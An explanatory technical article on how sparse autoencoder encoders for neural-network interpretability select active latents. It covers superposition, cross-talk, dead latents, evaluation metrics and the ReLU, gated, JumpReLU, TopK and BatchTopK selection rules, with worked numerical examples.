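# Sparse autoencoder encoders: how active latents are chosen and whether correlations between them can be represented

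## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what is the encoder for?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that the larger network holds at one layer, for one word fragment (a token) or one patch of an image, and rebuilds that list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, so a person can read what the network represents at that point from the few active directions. The encoder picks the active directions and sets their strengths, and the decoder uses those strengths as weights to add the directions up.

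### Superposition

The list of numbers is the activation vector, written x. Its individual entries are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents each property of its input, or feature, as a direction, and x is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word superposition for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Overlap means the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two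 features can overlap without ever being active on the same input, because overlap depends only on their directions.

The overlaps can be small. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound only requires the worst pair to overlap by at least about 0.035. In the artificial activations of this size in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the average feature overlapped with its nearest neighbour by about 0.15. But small overlaps add up when a feature's strength is read off in the obvious way, by taking the dot product of x with the feature's direction. The result is the true strength plus an unwanted contribution, called cross-talk, from every other active feature, equal to that feature's strength times its overlap with the first.

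Whether cross-talk causes errors depends on how many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −1/2. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and x is the zero vector, the same as if nothing were active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

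Another of their examples shows why the readout has to be nonlinear. Two features point in opposite directions, and each is on independently with probability p. A readout that zeroes negative values is wrong only when both features are on. It captures a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rare. The best linear readout captures half, however rare the features are.

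### The equations

The picture behind a sparse autoencoder is therefore x ≈ Dz. D is the dictionary, a matrix with one column for each direction, and a single column is also called an atom. The code z lists the strength of every atom, and nearly all of its entries are zero. Researchers observe only x and have to estimate both D and z. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the model in its common form, which amounts to:

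z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector b is a learned offset, subtracted from the input to centre it before encoding and added back after decoding. W_enc, the encoder matrix, has one row for each entry of z. The dot product of that row with x − b, plus the corresponding entry of b_enc, is a score called the pre-activation. The function σ turns scores into strengths and sets most of them to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. W_dec is the learned dictionary, the estimate of D, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Some versions don't subtract b in the encoder, but this doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because adjusting b_enc has the same effect.

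Each entry of z is called a latent. The term is deliberately more cautious than "feature", because a latent is a unit of the autoencoder and may not match anything the studied network represents. The number of latents, m, is normally several times larger than d, the length of x. In present-day language models, d ranges from several hundred to many thousands. Autoencoders with 16,000 or 65,000 latents are common, and Shi and colleagues list much larger ones, including one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet.

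Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, often the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm), and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without pressure towards sparsity, an autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs without separating them into meaningful parts. Some designs replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents, which σ enforces.

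Halving every strength and doubling the length of every atom halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to close this loophole, which is to cap the length of the atoms.

### One training step

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe for training sparse autoencoders on Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. Each training step begins with text, here web pages selected for educational content. The language model processes the text as usual, and the researchers record its activation vectors at one chosen place, for instance after layer 10. Each batch holds 20,480 tokens and produces one vector per token.

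The encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent on every vector, and the selection rule then switches most latents off. He and colleagues trained for a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token. In their larger dictionary with a target of 80, about one latent in 800 is active. The decoder multiplies each active latent's strength by its atom, sums the results and adds the offset. The training program then measures the loss, works out how it would change with each weight, and adjusts the encoder, decoder and biases slightly to lower it. The language model stays fixed. No one specifies which concepts the dictionary should contain, and training favors atoms that allow the activations to be rebuilt accurately from only a few at a time.

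### Dead latents

When σ sets a latent to zero on some input, that input's reconstruction error sends no gradient to the latent's row of the encoder. A latent that is zero on every input therefore never learns, and it remains in the dictionary as a dead latent. Simon and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The pre-activation may be negative on every input, so ReLU always sets the latent to zero. In designs that keep only the k highest scores, the pre-activation may instead be positive but never among them.

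How often this happens varies enormously. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They trace the difference to the average activation vector, μ. At the start of training the biases are zero, and a latent with encoder row w has the pre-activation

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on content. Suppose one entry of x is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that entry gets a constant +10 from it and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. The random initial weights therefore already determine which latents fire before training begins.

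Simon and colleagues summarise the problem with a ratio, γ, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They estimate the share of ReLU latents that are dead at the start of training as Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. This gives practically zero at γ = 1 and about 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's γ. The formula assumes bell-shaped activations, which real networks do not always have, but γ still ranked initial ReLU death rates well across 454 combinations of model and layer (a Spearman correlation of 0.82). On AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand cut dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%, which is good evidence that the mean was the cause in that model.

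The most common remedy is instead an auxiliary loss during training, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones and so gives them a gradient again. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to the text embeddings behind medical search, this reduced the dead latents in one dictionary of 9,216 from about 2,713 to 38 on average, although results varied considerably between the three training runs. On the worst models that Simon and colleagues tried, however, the auxiliary loss could not bring the share of dead latents below 75%. Dead latents also make stated dictionary sizes misleading, because only about 12 million of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, were alive.

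### L0, FVU and MCC

L0, a measure used throughout the literature, is the number of latents active on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. A lower L0 makes the code shorter for a person to read but leaves fewer terms for rebuilding x.

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, measures the reconstruction:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

where E is the average over inputs. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Many papers report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU. Because a larger L0 makes a low FVU easier to reach, comparing the FVU of two autoencoders means little unless their L0 is similar.

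The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can be computed only when the true features are known, which in practice means on artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the absolute cosine similarity between every learned atom and every true direction, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and average the similarities of the pairs. A score of 1 means every pair matches perfectly. Random atoms score above zero because the pairing favors chance similarities. Some researchers instead compute MCC on the codes, pairing latents with features by how closely their strengths correlate across inputs.

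A good reconstruction, as measured by FVU, does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the true features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of 3,200 latents. Two widely used designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a learned atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features fired at the same rate, so this failure is not inevitable.

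### Sparse coding and the one-pass encoder

None of this strictly requires an encoder. Given a dictionary, one can search for the best code for each x separately, by minimising

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over z. This is sparse coding. Buchanan and colleagues note that finding the sparsest code is intractable in the worst case, but that the version with the L1 penalty is a well-behaved problem, and a simple procedure called ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) converges to its optimum. The drawback is cost, since every activation vector needs its own optimisation. An autoencoder spreads that cost. As Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, put it, training amortises the search: one shared encoder learns to predict the code in a single pass, at the risk of returning a worse code than the search would have found. The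 name for that loss is the amortisation gap. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the bargain is most attractive when the dataset is large and the dictionary much wider than the input, which describes language models well.

The two approaches are closer than they look. ISTA starts from z = 0 and repeats one update. With strengths restricted to non-negative values, as in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2013), the update is

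z ← ReLU(z + αDᵀ(x − Dz) − αλ)

where α is a small step size. In words: work out what the current code fails to explain, compare that remainder with every atom, raise or lower the strengths accordingly, and subtract a small amount so that weak latents drop to zero. On the first iteration z is zero, so the remainder is x itself and the update reduces to

z = ReLU(αDᵀx − αλ)

This is the standard encoder with W_enc = αDᵀ, b_enc = −αλ and x already centred. A ReLU encoder thus has the form of one step of ISTA, except that W_enc and b_enc are learned and need not equal these values.

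ISTA's later steps can turn off latents that the first step activates unnecessarily. Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.9 and the input equals the first atom, with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The first step gives strengths of 0.45 and 0.40, as if both features were present, but the best code is 0.9 and 0. From the second step on, ISTA subtracts the first latent's contribution from the remainder, so the second has less and less to account for. The second latent reaches zero after 44 iterations. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) describes the same problem in single-layer encoders, using two edge detectors with similar orientations. The simple encoder turns on both because it cannot "explain away" the second with the first.

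A trained encoder can reduce cross-talk by tilting its rows away from the atoms, but a plain ReLU encoder still computes each latent from one weighted sum, without using the remainder. Cross-talk matters more for interpretability than for compression, because a person reading the code cannot tell a latent that fires through cross-talk from one whose feature is present.

### History and present use

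Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding in 1996 to reproduce the properties of neurons in the mammalian visual cortex, which respond to small, oriented patches of an image (*Projecting Assumptions*, 2025). In 2010, Gregor and LeCun unrolled a few iterations of the search for a sparse code into a network and trained its matrices. One version matched the accuracy of the conventional algorithm it was modelled on with a tenth of the computation. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey returned to a single layer with the k-sparse autoencoder, which kept only the k largest activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of small language models and found latents whose meanings people could state in a few words.

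Researchers disagree about what sparse autoencoders are good for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not beat simple baselines. On 113 tasks of detecting a given concept in text, a classifier using the latents did no better than one using the raw activations, and plain prompting was better at steering a model towards a given concept. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the research lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that these tasks all start from a concept somebody has already named, whereas sparse autoencoders are strongest at listing concepts that nobody thought to specify. Their examples include finding which themes predict clicks on news headlines, and what a language model represents while it adds two numbers or plans a line of verse. The distinction fits the results they cite,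 though they concede that results on known concepts are improving too. He and colleagues also start from a known concept when they use their Qwen3 latents to steer the model towards refusing requests.

Researchers often use a related model, the transcoder, to follow a computation rather than only describe one point in it. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and a similar sparse code, but it learns to predict the output of an MLP block (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) from the block's input.

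## How do penalties and thresholds decide which latents are active?

After the encoder scores a latent, the rule σ determines whether the latent is active and how strong it is. The sparse autoencoders of 2023 determined both with one bias per latent and a penalty on large strengths. This method distorts the strengths, and in 2024 researchers proposed encoders that compute the two separately.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

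Take a dictionary with a single atom of length one, and an input that contains it with strength 3. If the encoder reports a strength of z, the loss with an L1 penalty is

(3 − z)² + λz

The loss (3 − z)² + λz has derivative −2(3 − z) + λ, which is zero at z = 3 − λ/2. At λ = 1 the best strength is 2.5, although 3 would rebuild the input perfectly. The loss is 2.75 at z = 2.5 and 3 at z = 3, so training moves z away from the correct value. This bias, called shrinkage, subtracts λ/2 from every strength, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. At λ = 1, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and any strength below 0.5 becomes 0.

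Shrinkage is easy to find in real autoencoders. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured it as the number that all reconstructions must be divided by to minimise their error. A value of 1 means no shrinkage. For ReLU autoencoders trained on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a language model from Google, the value was as low as 0.715.

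Longer atoms lower the L1 penalty without making the code sparser, so training also has to control their length. One way is to rescale every atom to length one after each update. Another is to multiply each strength by the length of its atom inside the penalty, so that lengthening an atom doesn't lower the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) credits this second method to Anthropic.

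A second weakness comes from ReLU itself. Because of cross-talk, a latent's score is often a little above zero when its feature is absent. Suppose the score reaches 0.8 on such inputs and equals the feature's true strength when the feature is present. Lowering the bias by 0.8 removes the false activations, but a true strength of 3 then comes out as 2.2. If the encoder row is scaled up until 3 comes out as 3 again, a true strength of 2 comes out as 1.64. With one bias, the encoder can remove the false activations or get the strengths right, but not both, and the L1 penalty pushes it towards removing the false activations.

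### Gated autoencoders

The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes the two decisions on separate paths:

gate = 1 if W_gate(x − b) + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0

magnitude = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + b_mag)

z = gate × magnitude

Two full matrices would double the size of the encoder, so the paths share their directions. Each row of W_mag is the corresponding row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, eʳ. This adds only two parameters per latent, a scale and a second bias.

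When the gate and magnitude paths share directions, the gate acts as a threshold on s, the weighted sum that both paths use. The gate opens when s exceeds −b_gate. At that threshold, the magnitude path gives b_mag − eʳb_gate. If this value is positive, the latent jumps from zero to it, then increases linearly with s. A feature's strength can therefore skip the low range where false activations lie.

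The gate is hard to train because it is a step from 0 to 1, which passes back no gradient, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for training the gate's bias. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's score, before the step. Because this penalty alone would only push the gates shut, they add an auxiliary loss, the squared error of a second reconstruction that uses the same positive scores as strengths. The penalty shrinks these scores, but the strengths in the final code come from the other path. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the auxiliary loss cannot alter the atoms.

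The auxiliary loss adds 50% to the computation of a training step, so the team gave the ReLU baselines 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. They judged reconstructions by "loss recovered", which measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The original activations score 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. At many places in the models they tested, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for the same score. In layer 20 of Gemma-7B, for example, a baseline with an L0 of 27.8 and a gated autoencoder with an L0 of 12.3 both scored about 97.1%. The baseline's shrinkage measure was 0.88 and the gated autoencoder's was 1.00.

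Little of this gain came from correcting the strengths. In a one-layer language model, the team froze the directions of a trained baseline and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap, so the L1 penalty must also have led the baseline to worse encoder rows and atoms. The team also tested whether an encoder benefits from using more than one weighted sum of the input per latent. They gave the two paths fully separate weights, so that each latent depended on two sums, and performance got slightly worse.

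Gated latents may be easier to understand, but the evidence for this is less clear. Raters judged 342 latents from the two larger models without knowing which design each came from. The gated ones scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26.

### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

If the gate amounts to a threshold, one can also learn the threshold directly and drop the second path. JumpReLU does this with one learned threshold θ for each latent:

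JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, otherwise 0

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine it with a penalty on the number of active latents, written ‖z‖₀, in place of the sum of their strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

In the example with one atom, the loss is now λ if the latent stays on at strength 3 and 3² = 9 if it is turned off. For any λ below 9, the best code is exactly 3. More generally, the best threshold is √λ, so λ = 1 discards features weaker than 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

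Ordinary gradient descent cannot find this threshold. If a latent's score is 1.3 and its threshold is 1, raising the threshold to 1.001 changes neither the latent's strength nor the number of active latents, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. The loss changes only when the threshold crosses the score, and then it jumps.

The average loss over many inputs behaves better. Raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off on a slightly larger share of them, so the average changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its gradient with respect to θ as

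(E[I | s = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of the latent's scores at the threshold, which determines how many inputs a small change in the threshold would affect. I is the increase in squared error when the latent turns off at the threshold. It equals 2θd·(x − x̂), where d is the latent's atom and x̂ is the reconstruction with the latent at half its strength. If turning the latent off adds less than λ to the error, the gradient is negative and training raises the threshold.

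Almost no input has a score of exactly θ, so the gradient has to be estimated from inputs with scores nearby. The training program sums I − λ over the inputs whose scores lie within a window of width ε around θ, then divides by ε and by the batch size. In practice it gets the same number from a straight-through estimator, which uses the real jump in the forward pass and replaces it in the backward pass with a ramp of width ε, which has a slope. The window is a statistical kernel, and its shape makes little difference, but its width matters. If scores near the threshold have a density of 1, a window of 0.001 contains about four inputs in a batch of 4,096, so the estimate is noisy. A wide window contains more inputs, but some are too far from the threshold to be representative. The team chose 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

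The L0 penalty acts on the thresholds alone. The encoder rows and atoms learn only to reconstruct, which is why the strengths don't shrink.

A threshold can remove weak cross-talk, but it does not explain anything away. For example, if two atoms again have an overlap of 0.9 and the encoder rows equal the atoms, an input containing only the first atom at strength 1 gives the second latent a score of 0.9. A threshold of 0.95 correctly keeps that latent off. If the first atom's strength is 1.2, the second latent's score rises to 1.08 and it wrongly fires. If the input is instead the second atom alone at strength 0.9, the second latent's score is 0.9 and the threshold wrongly keeps it off. The right cutoff depends on what else is in the input, but θ is the same for all inputs.

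### What the 2024 comparisons measured

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with gated autoencoders and with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU disturbed the language model's predictions less than gated autoencoders did, and the same amount as TopK or slightly less. Five raters found the latents of all three about equally interpretable. The team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement", and their published comparison covers only one language model.

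These comparisons rest on the trade-off between reconstruction and L0, which should be interpreted with caution. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found, on artificial data, that a dictionary of the true features can reconstruct worse than a wrong one if L0 is below the number of active features. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether latents reflect meaning. It used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about teeth. The strongest latent on the word should be the same if the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and different otherwise. Plain ReLU did best on this measure, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The test used only the strongest latent, and mostly the small model GPT-2, so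 it is weak evidence that ReLU is better in general. It does show that an improvement in the trade-off need not carry over to the latents' meanings.

### The cost of training

With all these penalties, λ alone does not determine how many latents will be active. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results for gated autoencoders on Gemma-7B, the same λ of 0.001 gave an L0 of 3.0 in layer 6, 8.2 in layer 20 and 54.4 in layer 27. Anyone who wants a particular L0 therefore has to train several autoencoders for each layer, with different values of λ, and measure the L0 of each.

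Dead latents complicate the search. Two ReLU baselines on layer 13 of the same model had the same λ but different learning rates. At 0.00075, 26% of the latents were alive, compared with 65% at 0.001. The team saw little pattern in which of the runs went wrong. They used resampling, which resets dead latents at intervals during training, but it also raised L0 and made the runs harder to compare. In the experiments on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU had few dead latents without resampling, while the original gated recipe left about 40% dead in one layer.

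JumpReLU's thresholds are slow to respond, which makes training difficult. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post that accompanies *Sparse but Wrong*, describes runs that used the original recipe and needed about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and a larger λ seemed to have no effect, so training looked broken.

The published settings may partly explain this. The program learns the logarithm of each threshold, starting from a threshold of 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.00007. Its optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step on average. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 therefore takes at least about 56,000 steps, or 230 million tokens, even if every step raises it. Many steps do not, because the window is narrow and the gradients are noisy, so the rise takes longer.

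### Anthropic's recipe

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a different way to train JumpReLU. The penalty for each latent is

λ tanh(4 · zᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its atom. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. A latent with a length-weighted strength of 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, and one with a strength of 1 adds 0.999λ. For strong latents the penalty is practically a count, like L0, and it barely pulls their strengths down: its slope is 4λ at zero but only about 0.005λ at a strength of 1. Weak latents do feel a pull, and unlike the L0 penalty it reaches the encoder rows and the atoms as well as the thresholds.

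Anthropic also uses a much wider window, ε = 2, for activations scaled to an average length of √d, where d is the number of entries in each activation vector. With d = 3,600, this window is about thirty times as wide as the one in *Jumping Ahead*, relative to the size of the activations.

Two further measures deal with dead latents. A small extra loss applies whenever a latent is below its threshold, so that inactive latents still receive a gradient. Before training, Anthropic also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. The coefficient λ then rises linearly from zero throughout training, which gradually makes the code sparser.

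Experiments on artificial data give some support for starting dense. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on inputs with 11 active features on average and changed the permitted L0 during training. Autoencoders that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 found the correct features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong atoms.

According to the 2025 post, autoencoders trained with Anthropic's recipe respond to λ as readily as those with an L1 penalty, and they need far fewer tokens than with the original method. On artificial data, they also tended to settle near the true L0 over a range of λ, though less reliably than L1 autoencoders. Anthropic presented the recipe as informal notes and did not test most of its parts separately, so it is unclear which change matters most.

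### Aiming at a chosen L0

A more direct way to avoid the search over λ is to put the desired number of active latents, L*, into the penalty. *Jumping Ahead* suggested this in 2024, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the form

λ · (2/L*) · (‖z‖₀ − L*)²

The slope of this penalty with respect to the number of active latents is 4λ(‖z‖₀/L* − 1). It is zero at the target, pushes thresholds up when too many latents are active, and pushes them down when too few are. The same straight-through estimator supplies the gradients. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested their version on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, L0 ended close to the target, and the reconstructions were about as good as with the ordinary L0 penalty.

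As written, the formula applies to each input separately. Averaged over inputs, it equals the squared distance between the mean L0 and the target, plus the variance of L0. It therefore also penalizes using many latents on complicated inputs and few on simple ones, which the plain L0 penalty permits.

Gemma Scope 2 is the largest recent release to use these methods. Google DeepMind (2025) published it on 19 December, with sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The targets range from 10 to 150 active latents, and the dictionary sizes from about 16,000 to a million latents. The thresholds and the window both start at 0.001, as in 2024, and λ rises from zero over the first 50,000 steps.

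The release also adds a penalty on latents that fire too often, a known side effect of methods that reduce shrinkage. In the 2024 experiments, JumpReLU and TopK had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, though never more than about 80 in a dictionary of 131,000. A latent's firing rate is its average contribution to L0, so the straight-through estimator can provide a gradient for this penalty too. With a strong enough penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated these latents.

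All the released models apply JumpReLU when they run, but the accounts of their training differ slightly. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the quadratic penalty as the method for every model. According to the technical paper, the team typically trained the models that span several layers with BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents across a whole batch, then converted them to JumpReLU.

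The older rules are now less common. ReLU with an L1 penalty is used mainly as a baseline, and the gated design is used mainly in research variants such as the sign-aware one of 2026. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the current state of the art, and they train their own JumpReLU autoencoders with Anthropic's recipe. In principle JumpReLU is more flexible, since each latent has its own threshold, whereas a trained BatchTopK autoencoder normally applies a single threshold to all latents. According to the 2025 post, most researchers still chose BatchTopK because it was much easier to train.

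## What changes when the number of active latents is fixed?

If the selection rule sets the number of active latents, there is no need to search over λ. For this reason, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) returned to the 2013 k-sparse autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and trained it on activations from GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### TopK

Their encoder is

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

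where TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² alone. It needs no L1 term, because every code has k active latents whatever the weights are.

Without a penalty, nothing pulls down the strengths of the active latents. Gao and colleagues tested this by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents, then searching for the strengths that minimised the error. For ReLU autoencoders, the best strengths were larger on average than the encoder's, a sign of shrinkage. TopK autoencoders showed no such tendency. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between ReLU and TopK autoencoders, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found much the same with gated autoencoders.

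On any single input, TopK acts like JumpReLU with a threshold just below the kth highest score, but this threshold changes from input to input. This helps with the two atoms from the previous section that overlap by 0.9. The first atom alone at strength 1.2 gives scores of 1.2 and 1.08, and the second alone at strength 0.9 gives scores of 0.81 and 0.9. No fixed threshold for the second latent can exclude 1.08 and admit 0.9, but TopK with k = 1 picks the right latent both times.

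TopK succeeds here only because k is right. Suppose the first input also contains a third feature, perpendicular to the other two, at strength 0.5. The scores are now 1.2, 1.08 and 0.5. With k = 2, TopK keeps the false 1.08 and drops the real 0.5, because it ranks the scores without subtracting what a stronger latent has already accounted for.

On GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at equal L0 and about as well as gated autoencoders. A replication on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, found the same ordering, even though its TopK version had no treatment for dead latents. Gao and colleagues also used simple token patterns to describe when each latent fires. At similar L0, these patterns matched over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. This suggests TopK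 latents have fewer stray weak activations.

### The auxiliary loss for dead latents

Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die.

They use two countermeasures together. At the start of training, each encoder row points in the same direction as its atom. During training, they add the auxiliary loss described earlier. The training program typically counts a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and on each input it computes

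e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z_dead

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here e is the reconstruction error left by the live latents. The vector z_dead contains the scores of the 512 dead latents with the highest pre-activations on that input, and zeros elsewhere. The weight α is small, typically 1/32. As the encoder rows of the dead latents turn towards this error, their scores rise on inputs that the live latents reconstruct poorly, and some of the dead latents enter the top k again.

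The auxiliary loss increases training compute by about 10%. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in an autoencoder for GPT-4 were dead.

### Choosing k

The loss gives no guidance on k, because a larger k nearly always reconstructs better. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the error of a TopK autoencoder with m latents as

FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

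With 131,072 latents, this gives about 0.42 at k = 32 and 0.34 at k = 128. The second term, about 0.20 at k = 32, does not depend on m, so that error would remain however large the dictionary grew.

The best value of k is different for other measures. On GPT-2 small, token patterns described the latents best when k was small. The latents' ability to detect known concepts, such as sentiment, rose with k and then fell. Removing a single latent affected fewer of the model's output tokens as k grew, but this trend reversed at k = 512, where k was close to the number of dimensions in the activations (768) and many latents fired on a large share of inputs.

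In the forum discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of the authors wrote that nobody really knew which k was best for interpretability, and advised training several autoencoders. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend comparing new methods at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. They found that better reconstruction at a given L0 does not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. A wrong k can also lead to wrong atoms in the dictionary when features fire together.

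Changing k after training works poorly. When Gao and colleagues raised k above its training value, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. Training on the sum of the loss at k and one-eighth of the loss at 4k fixed this, but made the results at k slightly worse.

### BatchTopK

TopK uses as many latents on an uninformative token as on a complicated one, which Gao and colleagues themselves called "likely suboptimal". *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead fixes the average number of active latents per input. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch, so the number can vary from one input to another.

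For example, in a batch of two inputs, input A might have pre-activations 5, 4, 3 and 1, and input B might have 2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With k = 2, TopK keeps the two largest from each input, which are 5 and 4 from A, and 2 and 0.5 from B. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight values, which are 5, 4 and 3 from A and 2 from B, so the average is still two per input.

If the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, and the pre-activations equal the true strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squared dropped values. This is 3² + 1² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 10.17 for TopK and 1² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 1.42 for BatchTopK.

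In trained BatchTopK autoencoders, the number of active latents does vary from token to token. In one that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that opens each sequence carries almost no information, and it produced a peak at the low end of the distribution.

The drawback is that an input's code depends on the other inputs in its batch. Suppose B shares a batch with an input C, whose pre-activations are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The four largest values are now 2, 0.5 and 0.4 from B and 0.3 from C. B has three active latents instead of one, although its pre-activations have not changed. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, the post that introduced the method, also notes that training batches mix tokens from many texts, but in use a batch may come from a single text whose tokens resemble one another.

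Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold after training:

θ = E[min{zᵢⱼ : zᵢⱼ > 0}]

Here zᵢⱼ is the strength of latent j on input i after selection, and E is the average over batches. The threshold is therefore the average of the smallest values that survive in each batch. If three batches give 2, 1.6 and 1.8, the threshold is 1.8. A then keeps 5, 4 and 3, and B keeps 2, whatever else is in the batch, because the rule compares each score only with a constant. The result is a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all latents. The average L0 is no longer exactly k and can drift on text unlike the training data.

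Switching to a threshold slightly improved the results on GPT-2 small. According to the post, this is because ranking within a batch amounts to applying a noisier version of the same threshold. Applying BatchTopK to an autoencoder trained with TopK, or the reverse, worked badly, so the selection rule also affects what the encoder learns.

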